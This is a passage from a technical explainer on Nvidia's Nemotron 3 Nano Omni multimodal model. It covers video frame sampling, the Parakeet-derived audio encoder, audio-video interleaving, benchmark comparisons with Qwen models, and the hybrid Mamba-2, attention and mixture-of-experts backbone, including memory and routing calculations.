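| Model card, lower resolution such as 720p | Up to 256, at 2 per second | Up to 2 minutes |
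| vLLM without explicit settings | About 32 | Any |
| vLLM's launch command | Up to 512, at 1 per second | About 8.5 minutes |

The two-minute limit matches the training, since 256 frames at two frames per second cover 128 seconds. The context window has room for more, as 256 frames take up only about 14% of it, even without EVS. The model can therefore process a longer video, but with more frames than in training or with frames that are farther apart.

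The launch command comes from vLLM's *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a post by Nvidia's Nemotron team. The command allows twice as many frames as were used in training and about four times the video length listed on the model card. Nvidia recommends between 128 and 512 frames on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, although its published comparison of frame counts stops at 256. Until someone tests 512 frames for accuracy, splitting a long video into two-minute clips is safer, though no single request then covers the whole video.

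Nvidia warns that the default of about 32 frames is too low for most real videos. The default is easy to overlook because the model still returns an answer. If frames are sampled every *g* seconds, an event lasting *d* seconds has a *d*/*g* chance of appearing in at least one frame when *d* is less than *g*, and is certain to appear otherwise.

| Setting | Gap between frames | Button flash, 0.3 s | Warning message, 1 s | Handing over a parcel, 5 s |
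|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames from 10 minutes | 18.75 s | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 32 frames from 2 minutes | 3.75 s | 8% | 27% | Certain |
| 1 frame per second | 1 s | 30% | Certain | Certain |
| 2 frames per second | 0.5 s | 60% | Certain | Certain |

With the default setting, the model will usually miss a one-second warning message in a two-minute screen recording. At one frame per second, it will see the message but probably miss the click that caused it. It can miss a click even at two frames per second.

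One frame is often not enough to show what is happening. A picture of two people holding a parcel does not show who is giving it to whom, so the model needs frames from before and after. For a quick gesture, such as a shake of the head, it may need several frames within a second.

### Results on video tests

Nvidia's main test of video understanding is Video-MME, which has multiple-choice questions about videos lasting from a few seconds to an hour. Without subtitles, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored 70.8 with reasoning off and 72.2 with it on. Its predecessor scored 66.0 with reasoning off but only 63.0 with it on. Qwen3-Omni scored 70.5, and Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.5-Omni Flash scored 77.0.

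The benefit of reasoning depends on limiting its length. In a separate test, the model scored 67.5 without a limit and 70.3 with a limit of about 13,000 tokens. Nvidia suggests that the limit may help by cutting off reasoning that has started to repeat itself. For video, Nvidia advises users to try the model both with and without reasoning.

*What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) independently tested how well six open models, including Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, classified 603 German-language news videos from TikTok. The models decided, for example, whether a story was about a conflict. Each model received 16 frames from at most the first two minutes, together with the sound, and had reasoning switched off. Across seven such questions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored higher when given the video than when given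 a transcript and the on-screen text, even though Nvidia lists only English as a supported language.

The number of frames made little difference. On a sample of 150 of the videos, going from 16 frames to 32 changed the models' scores by at most 0.01, and using only 4 lowered them by at most 0.04. News videos often repeat the same information in speech, headlines and pictures, so a few frames are enough to identify the subject. Pipal and colleagues caution that 16 frames can still miss a brief on-screen prompt, such as a request to follow the channel.

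## Hearing audio and matching it to video

The audio encoder in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni comes from Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, a recogniser for English speech that Nvidia released in May 2025.

### What comes from the speech recogniser

According to an Nvidia developer post, Parakeet is a transducer, a type of recogniser with an encoder, a decoder and a joiner. The encoder turns sound into vectors, the decoder keeps track of the text so far, and the joiner combines the two to choose the next piece of text. "TDT" stands for token-and-duration transducer. According to Nvidia's *parakeet tdt 0.6b*, the recogniser predicts each piece of text together with its duration and can output a time for every word.

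Nemotron 3 Nano Omni keeps Parakeet's encoder and drops the rest, so the backbone writes the transcript or the answer. Parakeet's decoder could only write down words, but the backbone can use anything the encoder's vectors still contain, such as laughter or a rising tone of voice. The backbone also has to write any word timings as text, and none of the tests in the technical report measures how accurate those timings are.

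*Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) describes the encoder's design, FastConformer, as a stack of layers that combine attention with convolution. Each convolution here covers nine neighbouring positions, or about 0.7 seconds, which suits the individual sounds in a word. Attention compares all positions, so the rest of a sentence can help to identify an unclear word. Parakeet uses the "XL" size, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

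FastConformer produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, while the older Conformer produced one for every 40. It shortens the sequence before the first attention layer, so the attention layers make only a quarter as many comparisons. With this and some smaller changes, Rekesh and colleagues increased the number of twenty-second recordings the encoder could process per second from 169 to 467, while the error rate fell slightly, from 5.19% to 4.99%. Speech loses little detail, because at 150 words per minute each word still gets about five vectors.

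Nvidia trained Parakeet on about 120,000 hours of English speech, according to the company's *parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2*. Humans transcribed 10,000 of those hours, and machines transcribed the rest. Training an encoder to recognise words does little to make it preserve the sound of a violin or a car engine, so Nvidia trained Parakeet further on music and other sounds before joining it to the finished model.

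### From a sound wave to tokens

The program converts the recording to a single channel with 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz mono). It then computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Three convolutional layers each halve the number of columns.

| Step | Positions per second | Time between positions |
|---|---|---|
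| Sound wave at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 0.0625 ms |
| Spectrogram | 100 | 10 ms |
| First halving | 50 | 20 ms |
| Second halving | 25 | 40 ms |
| Third halving | 12.5 | 80 ms |

Each remaining position becomes one token, so silence costs as much as speech.

Converting to 16 kHz removes frequencies above 8 kHz, which matters little for speech but makes music sound less bright. Converting to mono removes the difference between the left and right channels. Some call centres record the customer and the employee on separate channels. Sending those as two files may be better, because the model does not support telling speakers apart.

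Telephone recordings usually have only 8,000 measurements per second. The model accepts them, probably with little loss of accuracy, since Parakeet's own average error rate rose only from 6.05% to 6.32% when Nvidia simulated telephone sound. Noise raised the rate more, to 6.95% when speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise and 11.88% when the two were equally loud. In the omni-modal model's card, Nvidia warns of weaker performance when speech is less than 10 decibels louder than the noise or the microphone is distant.

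The program cuts long recordings into clips of 30 seconds, or 375 tokens each. The last clip holds the remainder, so a 75-second recording becomes two full clips and one of about 188 tokens. If the encoder processes each clip separately, as this description implies, an hour of sound requires about 17 million attention comparisons per layer instead of 2 billion. The disadvantage, as with image tiles, is that a word spoken at the 30-second mark can be split between two clips, and the backbone has to put it back together.

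### How long a recording can be

The most sound that could fit in the context window is:

262,144 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 20,970 seconds ≈ 5.8 hours

The other limits are much lower.

| Where the limit applies | Length of sound | Audio tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest recordings in training | 20 minutes | 15,000 |
| Model card | 1 hour | 45,000 |
| Nvidia's general start-up command | 2.9 hours | 131,072 |
| Full context window | 5.8 hours | 262,144 |

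The last two figures don't include the tokens needed for a question or an answer. A full transcript adds roughly 210 tokens per minute of speech, which lowers the maximum audio length for transcription from 5.8 hours to about 4.5.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* mentions that the model can fit more than five hours of audio, but this doesn't mean it is accurate at that length. Even the model card's one-hour limit is three times the longest recording in training. The report tests long recordings using TED talks, which rarely last much more than 20 minutes. Splitting longer files at a pause about every 20 minutes is safer, unless the question depends on the whole recording.

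The output limit is a more immediate problem. Nvidia's sample transcription request allows 1,024 tokens of output, enough for about five minutes of ordinary speech. With the same limit, the transcript of an hour-long meeting will stop near the beginning. An hour of speech takes around 12,600 tokens, and more with word timings.

The two-minute limit on video doesn't apply to a separate audio file. If the pictures in a long recording don't matter, the user can extract the soundtrack and send that alone.

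### Placing sound next to the picture

For a video with sound, picture and sound tokens alternate in time order. A ten-second clip at two frames per second has 20 frames, which become 10 tubelets, one for each second. At the largest frame size, the tubelets take 2,560 tokens and the soundtrack adds 125, so each second contributes 256 picture tokens and 12 or 13 sound tokens.

| Seconds | Picture | Sound |
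|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A cook stands in front of a blue jar and a red jar | "Now add the salt." |
| 4 | The cook touches the blue jar | Another voice says, "Not that one." |
| 5–6 | The cook reaches for the red jar | Silence |
| 7 | The cook lifts the red jar | A beep |
| 8–10 | The cook turns towards the oven | "That's the bread." |

To tell which jar contains the salt, the model has to connect "Not that one" with the hand on the blue jar, because nobody mentions jars aloud and nothing in the silent video refers to salt. An ordinary transcript would also leave out the beep, so it would be unclear why somebody suddenly mentions bread.

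Nvidia does not specify how finely the tokens alternate. If they alternate tubelet by tubelet, the words "Not that one" come directly after the frames they refer to. If the whole soundtrack came after all the pictures, about 1,600 tokens would separate the words from those frames, and in a two-minute video the gap could reach 30,000. Attention layers can connect tokens at that distance, but the Mamba-2 layers would have to keep the picture in their fixed-size summary across all the tokens in between. Alternating the tokens probably helps for that reason, although the technical report includes no test of it.

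A chain of separate models could add times to its transcript, which would solve the jar problem but not the missing beep. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a transcript loses by testing MiMo-V2.5, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The model answered 56.8% of questions correctly with video and sound, 48.7% with video and a transcript, and 26.8% with video alone, so the transcript recovered most of the benefit of sound. Hu and colleagues suggest that non-speech sounds, tone of voice and transcription errors may explain the rest.

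Nvidia's technical report says that alternating the tokens enables "joint temporal reasoning", but its model card lists "timestamps correlating audio and video" as unsupported. Both can be true if the model can tell roughly what happened together but can't give reliable times for it. That makes it a poor choice for jobs such as cutting a video at the moment somebody says a certain word.

### Results on speech and other sounds

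The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER), where lower is better:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Nvidia compared the model with Qwen3-Omni and, on some tests, with Qwen3.5-Omni Flash. The first two rows show WER in per cent. The others show scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Test | What it asks | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash |
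|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenASR | Transcribe short English recordings from eight collections | 5.95 | 6.55 | – |
| TED-LIUM Longform | Transcribe long stretches of continuous speech | 3.11 | 2.4 | – |
| MMAU | Answer questions about speech, music and other sounds | 74.6 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| VoiceBench | Respond to spoken questions and instructions | 89.4 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| DailyOmni | Answer questions about everyday videos of 30 or 60 seconds, with sound | 74.5 | 71.9 (73.6 in thinking mode) | 81.8 |
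| WorldSense | Answer questions about longer videos with sound | 55.4 | 54.0 | 57.8 |

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has the lower error rate on five of the eight OpenASR collections, but about nine-tenths of its overall lead comes from VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches (5.6 against 8.26), and SPGISpeech, a set of company earnings calls (1.98 against 3.69). Parakeet's training data included VoxPopuli recordings, which may have helped. Nemotron's average error rate is also slightly better than the 6.05 that Parakeet achieves on its own.

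Accuracy depends heavily on the type of recording. The model gets about one word in 64 wrong in clearly read audiobooks, and one in nine in the AMI collection of recorded meetings. The error rate for a user's own meetings will probably be closer to the AMI figure than to the average.

On long recordings, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni makes about 30% more errors than Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni seems to be better at TED talks, so length may not be the reason. On the short TED-LIUM recordings in OpenASR, Nemotron's error rate is also higher, at 3.44 compared with 2.38 for Qwen3-Omni. Nemotron's own error rate is slightly lower on the long version of TED-LIUM than on the short one.

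Nemotron 3 Nano Omni wins five of VoiceBench's nine parts. Its largest lead is in following precise instructions (88.7 against 80.6). It trails by the most on SD-QA, which asks factual questions in a range of English accents (71.4 against 78.1). According to the model card, the model may have trouble with some non-native speakers, though a lack of factual knowledge could also lower this score.

Nvidia writes in the model card that "Audio other than speech is out of scope," but it trained the audio encoder on about 68 billion tokens of music and other sounds, roughly two-thirds of the data in the main audio stage. The card also lists a music collection with 7.5 million samples and includes the model's score on the MMAU test. On MMAU, the model does slightly better on environmental sounds (76.9) and music (74.2) than on speech (72.8).

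The card probably describes what Nvidia is prepared to support, not everything the model can do. In it, Nvidia calls the detection of sound events a priority, which suggests that this work is unfinished. The model may well recognise a barking dog or a piano, but anyone who needs it to detect, say, breaking glass would have to test that themselves.

### Independent tests of sound and video together

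A model can score well on tests that use video with sound without using the sound. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-Plus the questions and pictures from several such tests, but no audio. It scored 68.8 on DailyOmni, not far below Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's 74.5 with sound. On WorldSense it scored 57.9, higher than Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Nemotron's small lead over Qwen3-Omni on these two tests is therefore weak evidence that it combines sound and picture better.

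Lin and colleagues built OmniReasoningBench so that its questions require both audio and video. One asks for the gap between a mother's birth year and the year engraved in a ring. The model has to take her age from the speech and the current date from a calendar in the picture, work out when she was born, and compare that with the engraving. Without sound, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly answered only 17.2% of the multiple-choice questions of this type.

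EvaOmni requires evidence as well as an answer. The model has to give the time spans in the soundtrack and in the picture that support its choice, and Hu and colleagues compare those spans with ones that experts marked. Their coverage score counts how many of the experts' spans the model's spans touch. Their stricter score measures overlap:

*B* = *s* · min(*O*ₐ, *O*ᵥ)

Here *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *O*ₐ and *O*ᵥ are the overlaps for audio and video. Each overlap is the time shared by the evidence spans and the model's spans, divided by the total time that either set covers. If the evidence lasts from second 10 to second 14 and the model answers with seconds 12 to 18, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

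The table compares the model with the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni. Lin and colleagues ran the first five tests, and Hu and colleagues ran EvaOmni.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Qwen3-Omni Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVideoBench (questions about videos of up to 30 minutes) | 42.1 | 37.2 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from instructional videos) | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| Video-MME-v2 (general video questions) | 38.4 | 36.5 |
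| LVOmniBench (long videos with sound) | 32.1 | 37.7 |
| OmniReasoningBench | 25.4 | 33.2 |
| EvaOmni, correct answers | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| EvaOmni, coverage of evidence | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| EvaOmni, precise location | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Neither Nemotron 3 Nano Omni nor Qwen3-Omni is clearly better. Most of Lin's co-authors work at Alibaba, and a Qwen model wrote the questions for OmniReasoningBench, which may have favoured Qwen3-Omni there. But the same paper contains some of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's best results. On OmniVideoBench it leads on questions about speech, music and other sounds, although it scores much lower on music (33.0) than on speech (43.0) or other sounds (42.9). Qwen3-Omni also scores lower on music, so those questions may be harder.

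The EvaOmni results are poor for both models. Guessing would give 25% on questions with four options, and human experts scored 96.8% for answers and 94.3% for precise location. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni got only 10.5% of the hardest questions right, which suggests that it sometimes failed to answer in the required form. Many of the videos, which last 1 to 12 minutes, also exceed the two-minute limit on the model card. Still, its precise-location score of 4.0 is consistent with Nvidia's warning about matching sound and picture by time.

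*Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) tests whether a model can use a scene's sound, with or without pictures, to infer what a user wants. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored lower than the non-thinking version of Qwen3-Omni on 11 of 14 measures. VoiceBench tests a different skill, since its users state their requests directly.

Alibaba has since described a successor to Qwen3-Omni in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the closed Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answered 58.2% of the EvaOmni questions correctly, more than twice as many as either of the older open models.

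## The language model that processes the joined sequence

Each token enters the backbone as a vector of 2,688 numbers. The backbone has 52 layers, and each layer computes an adjustment to every vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector in the sequence to choose the next token of its answer.

Nvidia's model card for the text-only backbone lists three types of layer. The parameter counts below follow from the sizes given in *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

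| Layer type | Layers | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 23 | Updates a fixed-size summary of the sequence | about 0.9 billion |
| Attention | 6 | Compares each token with all earlier ones | about 0.14 billion |
| Mixture of experts | 23 | Processes each token by itself | about 29.8 billion |

Only the 29 Mamba-2 and attention layers carry information from one token to another, so the model must use them to connect a spoken "Not that one" with a hand on a blue jar. The mixture-of-experts layers hold about 94% of the parameters but process each token separately. The six attention layers hold less than 0.5% of the parameters, although the model probably depends on them for most exact look-ups.

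### One Mamba-2 step

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced the Mamba-2 layer. In its simplest form, it updates a summary *h* at each token *t* and then reads an output *y* from it:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ · *h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new information and *a*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old summary to keep. *B*ₜ determines where in the summary the new information goes, and *C*ₜ determines which part to read. The layer computes all of these from the current token, so it can store a price in the summary but barely change the summary for a blank margin.

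Suppose a page lists three prices, 8, 6 and 4, and the summary has room for only two numbers:

| Price | *a* | *B* | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | (1, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 6 | 1 | (0, 1) | (8, 6) |
| 4 | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.5) | (9.2, 7.4) |

After two prices, the layer can recover the first one exactly by reading the first position. The third price has no position of its own, so it mixes with the other two, and reading the first position now gives 9.2 instead of 8. The summary still contains something about every price, but it no longer holds any of them exactly.

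Each Mamba-2 layer in the backbone has 64 heads, which are units that work in parallel, and each head stores its part of the summary as a grid of 64 by 128 numbers. The summary therefore contains 524,288 numbers per layer, however long the input is.

### One attention step

An attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key *k* and a value *v*. The current token produces a query *q*, and the layer compares it with every stored key to decide how much weight each value gets:

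*w*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ)

*o* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

(Working models also divide each product *q* · *k* by a constant.) If the query matches the keys of the same three prices with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the output is about 7.8, close to the first price. With a score of 8 for the first key, the output would be 7.997. The third price has not altered the record of the first, because each has its own key and value, but the store grows with every token.

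Nvidia uses grouped-query attention to limit that growth. Each attention layer has 32 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, so 16 query heads share each set. In the Nvidia paper *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of sharing made a hybrid's predictions only about 0.04% worse.

The attention formula doesn't include a token's position. Most language models add position information separately, but Nvidia leaves it out of this one. A Mamba-2 layer processes tokens in order, so its outputs already depend on what came before. Waleffe and colleagues tested a small hybrid with and without added positions after extending it to 16,384 tokens, and it scored slightly higher without them (53.4 against 52.6). Much of the model's information about timing therefore has to come from the order in which the program arranges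 picture and sound tokens, and from the written time labels.

### One routing step

Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts to choose from and uses six of them for each token. It also has two shared experts that process every token. (Another version of the model card, from Nvidia (2025), lists one shared expert. A single expert of twice the width would do the same computation as two, which may explain the difference.)

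The router gives each expert *e* a raw score *r*ₑ for the token's vector *x* and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

*s*ₑ = sigmoid(*r*ₑ(*x*))

It then picks the six experts with the highest *s*ₑ + *b*ₑ, where *b*ₑ is a correction that keeps the work evenly spread. During the backbone's original training, Nvidia raised the correction in small steps for experts that received too few tokens and lowered it for those that received too many. The output is a weighted sum, in which *g*ₑ is proportional to *s*ₑ:

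*y* = shared experts(*x*) + Σₑ *g*ₑ *E*ₑ(*x*)

In a smaller layer that chooses two of four experts, the step might look like this:

| Expert | Score *s* | Correction *b* | Total | Chosen? | Weight *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | No | – |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No | – |

Expert 2 suits the token better than expert 3, but the router doesn't choose it because it has been receiving too many tokens. The number of tokens an expert processes therefore depends both on how well it suits them and on the need to keep all the experts in use.

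The router selects six experts for each token in each of the 23 mixture-of-experts layers, so one token uses 138 of the model's 2,944 routed experts. For a 256-token block of video, the router makes 1,536 selections per layer, enough to use each of the layer's 128 experts 12 times.

### Memory for a 200,000-token request

The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. For each token, one attention layer stores a key and a value for each of two sets, and each vector has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is:

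2 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 1,024 bytes

The six attention layers need 6,144 bytes of cache per token, so the cache for a request of 200,000 tokens takes up 1.23 gigabytes. If the 23 Mamba-2 layers were attention layers of the same kind, the cache would take up 5.94 gigabytes.

The Mamba-2 summaries need space too, but it doesn't grow:

23 × 524,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 24 megabytes

Some programs may store the summaries at four bytes per number, which doubles this figure without changing the picture.

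One Mamba-2 layer uses as much memory as one attention layer does for 1,024 tokens. For shorter sequences, the Mamba-2 layer uses more, and for longer ones its saving grows with every token. The table uses the request sizes worked out in earlier sections.

| Request | Tokens | Cache and summaries | With attention in all 29 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 15 | 24 MB | 0.4 MB |
| Full-HD screenshot | 2,000 | 36 MB | 59 MB |
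| One-minute screen recording with sound | 16,000 | 122 MB | 475 MB |
| Long document of nearly 100 pages | 200,000 | 1.25 GB | 5.94 GB |
| Full context window | 262,144 | 1.63 GB | 7.78 GB |

Long videos and documents benefit most because pictures turn into so many tokens. A typed question doesn't benefit, but it needs very little memory anyway.

The saving matters most when several people use the model at once. The full-precision weights take up 62 gigabytes, leaving at most 18 on an 80-gigabyte chip. That is enough for 14 requests of 200,000 tokens, or three if all 29 layers used attention. In practice fewer would fit, because the program also needs working memory.

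Sharing keys and values saves more memory than the Mamba-2 layers do. If each of the 32 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache for six layers would be 16 times as large, or nearly 20 gigabytes for one request.

Attention still accounts for much of the model's computation on long inputs. At 200,000 tokens, comparing tokens and combining their values in the six attention layers takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations per token on average, while multiplying by all the active weights takes about 6.4 billion. With 29 attention layers, the attention operations would rise to about 48 billion, so the hybrid design cuts the total from roughly 54 billion to 16 billion.

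In a post for developers, Nvidia credits the design with "up to 4x improved memory and compute efficiency" but doesn't say what it is comparing. The estimates here, a factor of 4.7 for memory and 3.3 for computation, are in the same range, but they apply only to very long requests, and the hybrid layers save almost nothing on a short question.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

The known weakness of layers like Mamba-2 is exact recall of details from far back in the input. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for any model whose only memory of the input has a fixed size. It cannot reliably copy a random text that contains more information than the memory can hold. If the memory has |*S*| possible states, and the text has *L* tokens drawn from a vocabulary of *D*, then:

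chance of an error > 1 − |*S*| / *D*ᴸ

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Once there are more texts than states, some texts have to share a state, and the model cannot tell them apart.

The backbone's summaries could in principle record several million tokens of typed text, far more than it has to handle. They hold about 12 million numbers, or 193 million bits at two bytes each, and identifying one text token takes fewer than 20 bits. Image tokens can take much more space because they don't come from a fixed vocabulary. Storing every number of every image vector would fill the summaries after about 4,500 tokens, less than 2% of the context window, although neighbouring patches have so much in common that the model wouldn't need to store them in full.

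The practical problem is learning what to store and how to find it again. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the attention-only models needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, the fixed-memory models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length.

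Waleffe and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. They gave each model a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. The attention-only model was almost always right on lists up to 4,096 tokens long, the longest input it had trained on. The pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models started making mistakes at around 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which the researchers call "fuzzy memory", but a partly correct telephone number or invoice number is useless.

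Naming the person before the list helped the Mamba models, since they could then search for that name as they processed the list, but they still failed on lists shorter than 4,096 tokens. Putting the question before a long document might help Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's Mamba-2 layers too. The benefit would probably be smaller, because its attention layers can look back at the document even when the question comes last.

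### Why a few attention layers help so much

Waleffe and colleagues then built a hybrid in which four of the 56 layers used attention. After training on longer texts, of up to 128,000 tokens, it could look up telephone numbers perfectly even in a list of more than 150,000 tokens. It also scored higher than the attention-only model on all 12 standard language tests, by 2.65 points on average. In smaller experiments, hybrids did best when about 8% of their layers used attention. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's backbone, 11.5% of the layers use attention.

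Other researchers have switched off attention in trained hybrid models to see what it was doing. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested whether three models could find a sentence hidden in a longer text. Without attention, all three scored 0%, and repeating the text and question didn't help. With only about 15% of its attention heads left on, Jamba, the largest model, still found the sentence almost every time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 6 points with those heads on and by about 42 with none.

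*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a more selective experiment. Disabling just nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B cut its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on tests of stored knowledge stayed at 70%. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), the researchers replaced the heads of an attention-only model with fixed-memory ones. Keeping the ten attention heads most important for retrieval raised accuracy on a look-up test from 13.2% to 99%.

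These results support Nvidia's choice to keep a small number of attention layers. They also mean that a hybrid's exact recall may depend on very few parts. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the fixed-memory layers contribute nothing to retrieval, which may go too far. The rest of each model was trained with attention, so removing it could also have disrupted the remaining layers. Michalak and Abreu also used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, a tiny part of Nemotron's context window.

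Nvidia tested the base version of the text-only backbone at longer lengths with RULER, a set of tasks that includes finding, tracking and counting items in long texts:

| Length of text | Nemotron 3 Nano Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B Base |
|---|---|---|
| 64K tokens | 87.5 | 63.6 |
| 128K tokens | 82.9 | 60.7 |
| 256K tokens | 75.4 | – |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, uses attention throughout, so having more attention layers does not guarantee better recall. Training also matters, and Nvidia trained the backbone for long texts in an extra stage of 121 billion tokens, which included artificial retrieval exercises. Even so, the backbone's score drops by 12 points between 64K and 256K tokens, and the model is more likely to miss a detail in a very long request than in a short one.

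Combining facts from several documents is another possible weakness. Waleffe and colleagues found that the hybrids matched or beat attention-only models on average across 23 long-text tasks, but had trouble with three that required evidence from more than one document. Comparing a total on page 40 with a table on page 12 is a similar problem. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's lead over Qwen3-Omni on MMLongBench-Doc suggests that later training can make up for much of this weakness. For an important comparison, it is still safer to send just the relevant pages.

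### Whether experts specialise by type of input

The router chooses six experts for each token in each layer, and two neighbouring patches of the same image may go to different experts. In the same developer post, Nvidia writes that the model "activates the expert required for each task and modality" (type of input, such as images or sound). Taken literally, this is wrong, because the router doesn't identify the task and then pick an expert for it. Only the vision and audio encoders serve a single type of input.

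The claim could still be true in a looser sense if image tokens tended to go to some experts and text tokens to others. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* includes no analysis of this. The experts began as parts of a text-only model, so any specialization in images or audio must have developed during the later training.

Experts in other models do develop such preferences. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) took equal numbers of image and text tokens and recorded which experts processed them in three open models. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 462 experts received almost only image tokens. Gemma 4 showed a similar divide, while Kimi-VL's was less clear. None of the three models was designed to divide the work this way.

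There is less evidence that experts specialise by task. *MoTE* (2025) found that a small model used its experts in much the same way across tasks, but differently for images and text. *MoEMB* (2026) found that routing in a model with 256 experts per layer depended far more on the type of input than on the task. Photos and videos used largely the same experts, while document pages and text were each routed differently. If Nemotron 3 Nano Omni behaves similarly, a scanned contract and a holiday photo may use different experts even though both are images.

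Subject matter also affects which experts respond. Marsili and colleagues identified the experts that responded most to medical images, mathematical figures or satellite pictures. Training only the experts relevant to a subject matched or beat training the whole model, while updating 22% to 47% of its parameters. This is the best support for Nvidia's claim, though one subject can involve different tasks, such as summarising an X-ray and finding a fracture in it.

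The word "required" is also a problem, because a router may send tokens to an expert that the model doesn't need. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* by switching experts off. In the same three models, they looked for experts that image tokens used more than average, and over ten times as often as text tokens did. They then removed these experts and measured the effect on five tests of image understanding. Separately, they switched off all the routed experts, first only for image tokens and then only for text tokens (the question and the answer).

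| Model | Experts used almost only for images | Score change without them | All routed experts off for image tokens | All routed experts off for text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 727 of 6,144 | −0.8 | −3.0 | −45 |
| Kimi-VL | 144 of 1,664 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −37 |
| Gemma 4 | 123 of 3,840 | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37 |

In Qwen3-VL, the image experts accounted for a quarter of the expert selections for image tokens, yet removing them made almost no difference. Removing the same number of experts at random lowered performance by 2.4 points. The image experts did ordinary processing of informative parts of the picture, but other experts could do it instead. All three models depended much more on the experts that processed the question and answer, even when the question was about an image.

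Reading text in images was the exception. When the routed experts were turned off for image tokens, TextVQA scores fell by 10 points for Qwen3-VL, 17 for Kimi-VL and 55 for Gemma 4. The experts therefore seem to matter more for documents and screens than for ordinary photographs.

Ge and colleagues trace many of the image experts to load balancing, which spreads tokens across all the experts. Images produce far more tokens than text, so sending them to experts that text rarely uses is an easy way to even out the load. When the researchers removed Kimi-VL's balancing correction, the number of image experts fell from 144 to 53 and the model performed about as well as before. Balancing can't explain all the image experts, since 53 remained, and the specialisation in *MoEMB* developed during training without a balancing penalty.

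Of the three models, Kimi-VL routes tokens most like Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Both choose six experts per token, add two shared ones and use a balancing correction. Nemotron therefore probably has some experts that mostly process images, and it may be able to do without many of them. But none of the three models has Mamba-2 layers, and neither Marsili's group nor Ge's tested sound, so there is little basis for predicting whether Nemotron has audio experts.

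Nvidia's efficiency claim doesn't depend on whether the experts specialise, because the model saves computation by using only six of its 128 routed experts for each token, whichever six they are. Specialisation would matter to someone who wanted to shrink the model for a single job, such as reading invoices, by deleting the experts that job seldom used. Because the weights are open, that person could record which experts the router chose, switch off the seldom-used ones and measure the loss on real invoices before deleting them.

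## Setting the model up for a job

Storing the model's parameters in fewer bits is a much easier way to shrink it than deleting experts, which takes careful testing. Nvidia has already done this by releasing the model in three precisions. Anyone setting it up has to pick a precision, decide whether the model should reason before it answers, and divide the context window between the inputs and the answer.

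### Choosing a precision

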